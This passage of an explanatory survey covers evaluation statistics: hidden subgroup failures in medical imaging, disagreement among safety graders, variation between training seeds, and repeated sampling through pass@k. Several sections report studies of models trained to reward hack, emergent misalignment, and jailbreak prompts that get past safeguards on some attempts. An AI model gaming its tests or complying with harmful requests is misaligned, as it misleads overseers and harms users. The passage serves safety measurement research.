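Later work suggests that the bottleneck matters more for training than for what a model can represent. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a hidden vector of two numbers can give the most likely word its correct probability if the word vectors are suitably positioned. Finding those positions is harder, because during training the corrections for every word in the vocabulary must pass back through the much shorter hidden vector. In five model families, 95% to 99% of the corrections' magnitude was lost there. In one experiment, a model that only had to repeat a single symbol learned to do so with 16,384 possible symbols but not with 131,072, although a solution exists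 for both.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open base models, with how often each next word followed a phrase in their training text. For about 84,000 phrases, a distribution limited only by the bottleneck could fit the real frequencies far better than the trained models did, so the bottleneck explains little of their error. Among phrases that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model tended to do worse when the next word was more uncertain (correlation 0.81). But in all four published examples, its probabilities were more spread out than the real ones, which is the opposite of favouring the largest mode.

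### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

A classifier can also do well on average and badly on a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. When a radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, many of the missed cases had no drain. Labelling the drains in the test images showed how large the difference was:

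| Cases of collapsed lung | Share of cases | AUC | Share of the network's positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. (A weighted average of the two subgroups' AUCs would be 0.91 rather than 0.87, so the three comparisons probably didn't use the same X-rays of patients without the condition.) The network had partly learned to recognise the treatment, and it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are most at risk. The test set included these patients, but they had little influence on the overall score.

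Smaller subgroups are even easier to miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but roughly a third of the misses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models, which process both images and text, still fail on particular diagnoses, and that their average accuracy hides these failures.

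Doctors can label subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. Another method groups images automatically by the network's internal features and looks for groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, even though the network was much better at spotting abnormal X-rays with hardware than at spotting those with joint degeneration.

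Later methods have had some success. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found the chest-drain problem again in two collections of X-rays. It also showed that a gap in accuracy between male and female patients was no longer statistically significant once both groups had drains equally often. A developer who knew only about the gap might have collected more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex without fixing the gap's main cause. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes each subgroup by the concepts that its images share. In a standard test where models mistake land birds photographed over water for water birds, it found that the absence of forest contributed to the errors as well as the presence of water.

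It is harder to say how many subgroups these methods miss. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a benchmark of 886 trained models with known weak subgroups, but only 118 of them involve a rare subgroup. On some of the supposedly weak subgroups, the model did better than it did overall. A benchmark can also only test whether methods find subgroups that someone already knows about.

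Small subgroups are a particular problem for clustering. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so a subgroup with 50 images could not have formed a cluster of its own. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make a network ignore details that don't matter for its task, such as how a hospital took the image, so its features may not separate a subgroup defined by those details.

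### Whether graders can predict a split vote

Safety tests often use classifiers or language models to grade the tested model's answers. These graders stand in for human judges, some of whom would call a given answer safe and others unsafe.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, gave language models the guidelines that human raters had followed and asked what share of raters would apply a label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. From each, they picked 200 items on which the minority held between a third and half of the votes. The average error was 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of model, whereas always answering 50% would have given an error of at most 17 points. The models were not told that every item was disputed, but they also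 detected little of the disagreement on their own.

On the disputed items, asking a model for the share of votes beat sampling ten answers and counting them in 98% of comparisons. Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat ordinary assistants in only 18% of comparisons. In a small sample of their written reasoning, they mostly assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. On four of the five datasets, a much smaller model trained on thousands of human vote shares did better than any of the language models. Training it with squared error does no harm here because the target is a share of yes-or-no votes.

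In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) instead used 14 benchmarks to compare the probabilities that graders give each rating with the ratings of individual people. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. The main grader, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average distance of 0.565. Adjusting its output probabilities to fit human ratings reduced this to 0.377, and adjusting its internal state reduced it to 0.352. Much of the mismatch can therefore be fixed without retraining the grader. Some of what remains may be noise, because each item has a limited number of human ratings.

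Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They used about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. Training on each label's share of the votes gave almost exactly the same results, and modelling each rater separately gave 83% and 55%. The researchers conclude that developers have to fix the problem when they collect the labels.

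But matching the majority is a poor test of whether a classifier has learned how readers split. Suppose 60% of all readers would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three random readers divide two to one, the majority chooses "hateful" only 60% of the time. A classifier that predicted the true split and gave the more likely label would therefore score 60% on disputed posts like this one. The 58% may be close to the best possible score, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on vote shares made the classifier's probabilities more accurate.

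A grader can also agree with people in general but not with a particular group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings and details of who gave them. Four language models passed a test of whether they could replace raters from the whole pool, but only one also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The failures were narrow, and thirteen tests give more chances to fail than one. Agreement among raters was about as low within the groups (0.14 to 0.25) as in the whole pool (0.20). Most of the disagreement is therefore within these groups, and a minority judgement need not come from a demographic minority.

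Some graders hardly ever use one of the labels. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examined graders that sort a model's answers to harmful requests into categories such as evasive and compliant. Out of 900 answers, some graders labelled 180 or 330 as evasive but none or only 9 as compliant. Such graders can still agree well with others overall because refusals are common and easy to recognise. This is mode dropping in the grader, and it would make a model seem safer than it is. Checking for it by counting how often a grader uses each label takes little extra work. The paper's original rule flags a grader if it uses a label no more than a third as often as another grader that gives that label to at least 10% of the answers.

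### How a 40% minority disappears

Suppose ten people judge each of 100 chatbot answers, and on every answer six say "safe" and four say "unsafe". A developer trains a grader on these judgements and uses it to score similar answers. Assuming that the grader learns its training labels perfectly, the share of unsafe judgements it reports depends on two choices:

| Training labels | Grader's probability of "unsafe" | Reported share, using top answers | Reported share, using average probabilities |
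|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of votes | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Using either the majority vote or the top answer is enough to remove the minority from the score. Three of the four combinations therefore give 0%, the same score as a chatbot whose answers nobody objects to.

*Bielik Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish text, combines the two approaches. It was trained on the percentage of people who put a text in each category, but most of its accuracy measures count a text as belonging to a category only if at least 60% agreed. A text that 59% of people considered hateful would therefore count as not hateful. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset, discarded images on which two grading models disagreed, but kept disputed requests and responses and gave them intermediate safety levels.

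Keeping a grader's probabilities can help even when a developer wants only a single score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores based on the whole distribution usually worked better than scores based on the top answer. But a 60/40 split can mean either that the grader expects 40% of people to object or that it can't tell what people would think. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) proposes formulas for separating the two. Collecting more human votes reduces only the second kind of uncertainty.

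### When a single label is right

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes. Suppose a rule forbids a chatbot from ever revealing a customer's card number, and an answer contains one. If four out of ten raters call the answer safe, they have missed the number, and a grader trained to give their view 40% weight would learn their error. Even a majority vote is only a substitute for checking the answer, since six raters could miss the number too.

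Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among raters, each with its own remedy. Raters who misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request instead of the chatbot's answer, need better training. An unclear rule needs rewriting. When raters understand the rule but hold different values, developers must decide how to account for those values. Oesterling and colleagues add that the last two causes can be hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

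Treating a real dispute as if it had one correct answer can lead developers to choose a worse grader. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial language models as graders of toxic comments. The usual method, which checks graders against a single label per item, picked a grader that performed 34% worse than the one they picked by allowing for more than one reasonable rating.

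A content filter still has to allow or block each answer, so someone must choose what share of raters has to call an answer unsafe before the filter blocks it. Guerdan and colleagues treat this choice as a policy decision, and the cut-off need not be half. With a cut-off of 30%, the filter would block all 100 answers in the example above. A developer who had stored only the majority labels could not apply that cut-off.

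## Identical training runs that end with different abilities

A developer who trains a model twice on the same data with the same settings gets two different models. They usually perform about equally well overall, but one can learn a skill that the other never learns.

### What a seed decides

Training starts by giving random values to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It then goes through the training examples in random order, a small batch at a time. A number called the seed fixes both the starting weights and the order. Early batches change the weights that later batches start from, so two runs with different seeds can end up doing the same task in different ways.

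Even using the same seed doesn't completely determine the result. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the initial training of an existing language model with a billion weights, using the same starting weights and order of examples. The hardware and software differed from the original run's, and graphics processors don't perform every calculation identically each time. After safety training, the new models were barely more similar in which harmful prompts they answered than models with different seeds.

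Large models are so expensive to train that developers rarely train the same one many times. A released model is therefore one sample of the models that the same recipe could have produced.

### Two clusters on the same task

A population of training runs is easier to study in tiny models. Zhao and colleagues, who retrained the 80 copies of a Qwen model, also trained hundreds of small models from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, a model writes out every number from one given number to another, such as from 5 to 9. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on numbers of 40 digits. At each model size, they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, each with its own seed.

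On the addition test, the smallest models all failed, so the histogram of their scores had a single peak. Once the models had about three layers, or two attention heads (the parts of the network that select which earlier symbols to use) per layer, a second cluster abruptly appeared at high scores. Zhao and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between each size's scores and those of the largest models, and it dropped sharply at that point. Among larger models, more runs landed in the successful cluster, but some still failed. Every model had trained until it stopped improving on the shorter examples, so a test at those lengths would probably not have separated the successful runs from the failed ones.

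Some researchers attribute sudden gains in ability to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, it gets a whole 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time, but raising the per-digit rate to 98% raises that to 45%. To check for this effect, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's largest error on any one symbol, which changes smoothly as the model improves, and found that the scores still formed two clusters.

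A third task, on English grammar, shows how two runs can learn different rules from the same examples. The models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and every question in the training data fitted both rules. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives correct English.

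With three layers, the 80 models' test scores had a single peak at around 70%. With six layers, most models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

### A smooth trend that looks like a jump

Suppose that a run either learns a skill and scores 90%, or fails to learn it and scores 2%. The chance of learning it rises steadily with model size:

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Scores from one run per size |
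|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly from 11% to 81%, but no run ever scores anywhere between 2% and 90%.

The last column shows one possible result for a researcher who trains a single model at each size. The skill seems to appear suddenly at size 3. The chance of one upward jump like this between sizes 1 and 5 is 57%. There is also a 41% chance that the scores go down at least once as the models get larger. Either pattern would be weak evidence about the underlying trend, which has no jumps or reversals.

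When Zhao and colleagues plotted scores against model size in their counting experiment, the curve for seed 93 had a sudden jump, while the curve for seed 205 was close to a straight line. The seed number doesn't explain this difference, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, which makes each point on a curve a separate random draw.

The average score can also be misleading. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider without adding layers, the average fell before it rose again. Scores among the models above 50% improved throughout, but the average fell at first because fewer runs reached that level.

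In the Qwen experiment, adding relevant training data had a similar effect to using a larger model. When exam questions made up 5% of the training text, most of the 80 copies scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20%, all the copies scored around chance or higher. A model three times as large reached that level consistently with only 10%. The copies shared almost all their weights at the start, so they are only a substitute for fully independent runs.

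### Skills that arrive at random times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar differences after ordinary training on text. They used Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to predict the 9 that should come next in a sequence that counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did.

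The models that succeeded did so at different points in training. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At about the same time, some attention heads shifted from attending evenly to focusing on the relevant earlier numbers. When Baherwani and colleagues put the new attention patterns into the last copy saved before the jump, it gained most of the improvement.

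Larger models tended to learn the skill earlier. A cluster of failures may therefore include runs that would have succeeded with more training, so its size can depend on when training stops.

### Do safety properties split too?

If two runs can learn different grammar rules from the same examples, they might also learn different rules about when to cheat or refuse. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that gives the right output only for the known test cases. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained five open models to reward hack, with five seeds each. They then tried several kinds of consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated attempts.

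In one of these methods, Diverse-Decoding, the model produces three answers to each prompt in different ways, a separate model picks the best, and the first model trains on the chosen answers. Reward hacking fell by 27.7 percentage points on average. But the standard deviation was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in about a fifth of the 25 runs.

Most of this variation seems to come from the choice of model. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking by 61.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 36.7 in its instruction-trained version and 44.7 in Mistral 7B. If those figures are averages over the five seeds, reward hacking must have risen by an average of about 2 points in the other two models, because the overall reduction was only 27.7. Differences between models would then explain at least 80% of the variance, and most of the runs that got worse probably came from those two models. The test had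 only 24 tasks, so some of the remaining variation may be measurement error.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for different outcomes more directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They wanted to find two runs where one model learned the advice at least as well as the other but stayed much better aligned.

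Training runs with different schedules seemed to split on a 24-question test, with a gap of 16 to 17 points out of 100. On tests with 200 or more questions, the largest gap was only 1.5 to 4 points, and the researchers concluded that the schedules had not produced meaningfully different outcomes. Each question was answered at least 50 times, so luck in individual answers can't explain much of the gap on the short test. The runs probably differed on particular questions, and these differences cancelled out over a longer list. The experiment varied schedules rather than seeds, and used one model and one set of training data, so it doesn't rule out a split in other settings.

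Chang and colleagues also found that models can differ in which prompts they fail. They trained 150 models, using 25 collections of pretraining text, three pretraining seeds for each and two seeds for the later safety training. Every model answered about 3,200 prompts designed to get around its safeguards, 20 times each. They then compared how often each pair of models failed to refuse each prompt:

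| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed therefore affected which prompts a model failed much more than also changing the text did. The text mattered more for the overall failure rate, explaining about half the variance between models. The pretraining run explained about a third and the safety-training seed about a fifth, but all three shares are uncertain.

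Seeds can also affect how much safety a model loses in later training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small chat models on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. The models granted more harmful requests afterwards in every case. In the most variable case, they granted between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. That is a wide spread, but all five runs led to the conclusion that the model had become less safe.

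These studies show that safety properties vary between runs, but they don't show two clusters like those in the addition task. Most used only three to five seeds per setting, too few to reveal a small cluster. *SimHack*, a 2026 paper on predicting reward hacking, notes that repeated reinforcement learning runs with the same recipe can start reward hacking at different times. A test partway through training could therefore find two clusters, runs that reward hack and runs that don't, even if every run would eventually do so.

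### Forecasts and findings from a few runs

Developers train small models partly to forecast what larger ones will be able to do. If a small model has a 30% chance of learning a skill, a developer who trains only one will miss the skill 70% of the time and may conclude that it requires a larger model. With nine runs, the chance of at least one success is 96%. A forecast should then track how both the share of runs that succeed and the average score among those runs change with model size, because a single average over all runs combines the two.

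For any one skill, luck may matter less in larger models, as it did in the Pythia experiment. But a large model may be near the threshold for a harder skill, and greater size can also create a split between identical runs, as in the grammar task. Training hundreds of the largest models to find out would cost too much.

Safety researchers face the same problem when they test a training method. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds unless otherwise stated, and reports the average. If one run in five turns out badly, a set of three will include no bad runs 51% of the time. Even when one of the three turns out badly, the average can hide it, because misalignment rates of 0%, 0% and 30% have the same average as three rates of 10%. Publishing the result of every run would show the difference without extra training.

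Counting runs can also overstate the evidence. When Africa and Mani applied five consistency methods to two models with 70 billion weights, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. In the smaller models, it had fallen in most runs. But each large model had only one seed, so the ten runs are evidence about just two models that had learned to reward hack. Other seeds might have given different results.

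### Testing one finished model

Other seeds don't matter to a tester who only wants to know how one finished model behaves, because the model's weights are fixed and its users will never encounter the models that other seeds would have produced.

A claim that a training method reduces reward hacking covers models that nobody has trained yet, so it needs evidence from several training runs, preferably on several base models.

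Seeds also matter when a developer replaces the finished model. If the developer repeats only the safety training, with the same base model and data, the new model will probably fail on nearly the same prompts, given the correlation of 0.984. If the developer also repeats the pretraining, the old list of failures is a less reliable guide, even if the training text hasn't changed.

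## Asking the same test question many times

Even one trained model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run. Most benchmarks run each question once, so a score of 50% could come from a model that can do half the tasks or one that can do all of them half the time.

### At least once and every time

Two measures separate these cases. Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds in at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

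pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages pass@k and pass^k over its tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, however many attempts it gets. A model that solves each task half the time also averages 50% on a single attempt, but its pass@10 is 99.9% and its pass^10 is 0.1%.

Pass@k is the better guide when someone can recognise a good answer, such as a programmer whose tests reject broken code. Pass^k matters more for an agent that issues refunds, because every mistake reaches a customer. For harmful requests, if "success" means the model complies, pass@k is an attacker's chance of getting an answer within k tries.

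Testers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of attempts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the obvious method, putting the observed success rate into the formulas, overestimates pass^k on average. If a model solves a task in two of four attempts, squaring the 50% success rate gives a pass^2 of 25%. The unbiased estimate is the share of pairs of attempts in which both succeeded, which is one in six, or 17%.

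### How success rates vary between tasks

Real models fall between the two extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents built on three open models attempt 500 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. Its pass@5 (the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (the share solved in all five) was 15.5%. If every problem had been equally hard for it, these figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. If it had always solved some problems and never solved the rest, both would have been 34.4%.

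*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a U-shaped curve fits the success rates on individual questions well. For a model with an average score of p, the density of questions with a success rate of x is proportional to x^(p−1) · (1 − x)^(−p), which is highest near 0 and 1. At an average score of 50%, the curve puts about 20% of questions below a success rate of 10%, about 20% above 90%, and about 59% in between.

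The same curve gives a rough prediction of pass@k and pass^k from the average alone. It can be compared with results from DeepSWE-preview and another of the coding agents, from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), where models write formal specifications for programs, and from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing:

| Model | Attempts (k) | Average | Pass@k | Pass@k from the curve | Pass^k | Pass^k from the curve |
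|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (coding) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 15.5% | 13.1% |
| Devstral-2 (coding) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 85.6% | 49.1% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (specifications) | 3 | 56.8% | 75.6% | 74.9% | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (auditing) | 8 | 69% | 87% | 92% | 44% | 39% |

In three of the four rows, pass@k is lower and pass^k is higher than the curve predicts, so the success rates cluster near 0 and 1 even more than the curve implies.

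Pass^2, the average of the squared success rates, gives a simple measure of the clustering. Subtracting p² from it, where p is the average score, gives the variance of success rates between tasks. Dividing that variance by its largest possible value, p(1 − p), gives the intraclass correlation, r, which is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every task and 1 if it solves each task either always or never. Wang's curve has an r of 0.5. For the 11 models in *FinancialAuditBench*, r ranges from about 0.39 to 0.70, with a median of 0.55. So success rates do cluster near 0 and 1, but about half of the variation in results comes from models solving a task on some attempts and failing it on others.

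Differences in r can change which model looks best. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both solved 29% of tasks on a single attempt, but GLM-5.2 solved 16% on all eight attempts (pass^8) and Kimi K3 solved none. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest single-attempt score of the 11 models, at 28%, but tied for third on pass^8, at 18%.

Two models can also differ in how consistently they solve the same tasks. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. A Gemini model solved 19 tasks on some attempts but not all, and never solved the other six. A Claude Opus model solved six tasks on all eight attempts, 11 on only some and eight on none.

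### Tasks that a model never solves

When a model fails a group of tasks on every attempt, the group can include tasks that it solves occasionally. *AOI* (2026) tested an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud systems on 86 tasks, five times each. The agent solved 14 tasks every time, 43 sometimes and 29 never, and the paper describes those 29 as hard limits of the agent's capability. Five failures are weak evidence for that, since an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task would fail all five attempts 33% of the time.

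*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) interprets such results more cautiously. A small coding agent failed all eight attempts at 83 of 128 tasks. A modified version, given eight attempts at each of those 83 tasks, solved seven of them at least once. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modification, because the original agent might also have solved the tasks with more attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 43% chance of failing all eight.

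These occasional successes also make the list of solved tasks unstable. In *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (2026), a study of models that turn compiled programs back into source code, tasks with low success rates moved on and off the list between runs. The total number solved changed comparatively little, so a tester who looked only at the total would think the model was consistent.

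With more attempts, more tasks get solved, but ever more slowly. If success rates follow Wang's curve with an average of 50%, the share of tasks still unsolved is 17.6% after ten attempts and 5.6% after 100. Halving that share takes about four times as many attempts, because the easier tasks are solved early and the remaining ones have very low success rates. If every task had a 50% success rate, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

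Pass@k can therefore show whether training has given a model new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose from about 52% to 61%, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant. The model mostly became more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Some declines were also not visible in the average. Among the banking tasks, the observed success rate rose on 69 and fell on 28.

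### Repeating harmful requests

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Larsen collected each model's 20 answers to a harmful request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), five at each. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen took the most common label among the answers to a request as the correct verdict, and measured how often a smaller number of answers gave the same one. The latest version of the study, which first appeared in December 2025, is from October 2026 and gives these rates of agreement:

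| Answers per request | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All four temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

The study's conclusion recommends at least three answers per request. Its abstract recommends one answer at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test combines several temperatures.

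These rates probably overstate how reliable a small test is, because the reference verdict is based partly on the same answers. At a single temperature, the reference verdict uses only five answers, so each answer is a fifth of the evidence it is checked against.

A more serious problem is that a majority verdict leaves out minority modes. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the majority verdict on 20 answers is almost certain to be a refusal. With only three answers, all three will be refusals 73% of the time, and at least two will be refusals 97% of the time. A test can therefore almost always agree with the majority and still miss the behaviour that matters most to an attacker.

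Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need to get a model to comply. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied in at least one of its 20 answers. The median number of tries needed in these cases was two, but they include requests that the model usually grants. In 31% of the 454 cases, an attacker would need more than five tries on average, which means the model complied in at most three of its 20 answers. These are the clearest minority modes in the data, and they make up about 4% of all combinations.

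Repeating a request also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. When Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer more than once, the grading model labelled the copies differently in 3.6% of pairs, compared with 0.4% for Llama. Even if a grader wrongly marks only 1% of refusals as compliance, it will make this mistake at least once in 20 answers for 18% of the requests that a model always refuses. A tester who reports pass@k for harmful requests therefore needs to read the answers marked as compliance.

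### Few prompts, most of the failures

Broadwater ran the three-answer safety test at temperature zero, described earlier, and then a deeper test on the same prompts. In the three-answer test, 14.4% of the four models' answers were failures on average, but 81.7% of the model-prompt combinations had no failures. The combinations with any failure therefore averaged about 2.4 failures in three answers, so most failures came from prompts on which a model failed consistently.

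The deep test collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Some prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced failures. Models with similar scores on the shallow test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Broadwater reports that the ranking of the models also changed, but doesn't say which models moved or by how much.

Differences in scoring or temperature, rather than repetition, may have caused that change. The shallow ranking used a scale that gave half a point for a refusal or partial compliance, while the deep ranking used the share of answers that failed. The deep test also added two higher temperatures. Comparing the first three answers with all 100 at temperature zero, on the same scale, would isolate the effect of repetition.

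Models can rank differently when they are compared by the chance of at least one failure over repeated attempts instead of by the average failure rate. A model that always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest looks worse on a single attempt than a model that fails 5% of the time on every prompt. But an attacker who tries each prompt 20 times would succeed on 10% of prompts with the first model and 64% with the second.

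### What temperature zero hides

Testers often use temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, so that others can reproduce their results. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides abilities and risks, because a single answer can't represent the distribution of answers a model could give.

A greedy answer, meaning one generated at temperature zero, may not represent the model's most common behaviour. Suppose a model that samples its words at random begins 40% of its answers to a dangerous request with "Sure" and complies, 35% with "I" and refuses, and 25% with "Sorry" and refuses. At temperature zero it always begins with "Sure" and complies, although it refuses in 60% of its sampled answers. If all the refusals began with "I", it would always refuse at temperature zero, and the 40% of answers that comply would never appear.

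Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They divided each model's accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. Claude's ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with random sampling. But they compared one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten sampled answers, and voting by itself can make a model more accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that taking several answers helps than that greedy decoding conceals ability.

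The coding agents provide a cleaner comparison, since Bjarnason and colleagues measured the average success of single attempts at both temperatures. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both. A test at temperature zero can therefore badly underestimate one model's success rate and be accurate for another's.

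Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, which can depend on what other users are asking at the time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that word. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. The run that continued with "Let me search" failed the task, while the one that continued with "Let me check" solved it.

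Temperature zero is the right setting for a product's safety test if the product always runs that way, but if users get sampled answers, the test should sample too.

### More prompts or more repeats

Testers usually have to choose between new prompts and more answers to the old ones. With M prompts chosen at random and N answers to each, the variance formula of Milletarì and Kundu can be written using the ratio r from above:

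variance of the average score = [ r + (1 − r)/N ] · p(1 − p)/M

More answers per prompt shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more prompts shrink the whole expression. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as coming from 400 different tasks would have given 2.5 points, roughly the standard error from running 400 tasks once each.

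Repeating each prompt without limit helps only as much as multiplying the number of prompts by 1/r. With an r of 0.5, as in Wang's curve, that means doubling the number of prompts. New prompts are also at least as good as repeats for finding a first failure, as the comparison of models A and B showed at the start.

Repeats are more useful when two models answer the same questions. Similar models tend to do worse on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation between questions but leaves the randomness in the answers. Wang found that this randomness was usually the larger source of error in such comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing their results question by question and averaging over many answers reduces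 this to between 2 and 4 points.

Repeats are also the only option when a tester cares about a fixed list of tasks and has already used them all. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement on their 500 problems requires about nine runs of each agent. Detecting a one-point improvement requires about 36. These figures don't account for uncertainty about how the agents would do on other problems.

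A tester who doesn't know whether repeats are worthwhile can find out by running a small number of them. In the coding test by Cheng and colleagues, 880 of the 1,100 answers were first attempts at different tasks, and the other 220 were repeats of a random sample. If the repeated runs nearly always agree, a single run per task is enough to estimate the score for that list precisely. If they often disagree, the single runs were unreliable. The method had an advantage on coding tasks, but in tests of agents it beat ordinary random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

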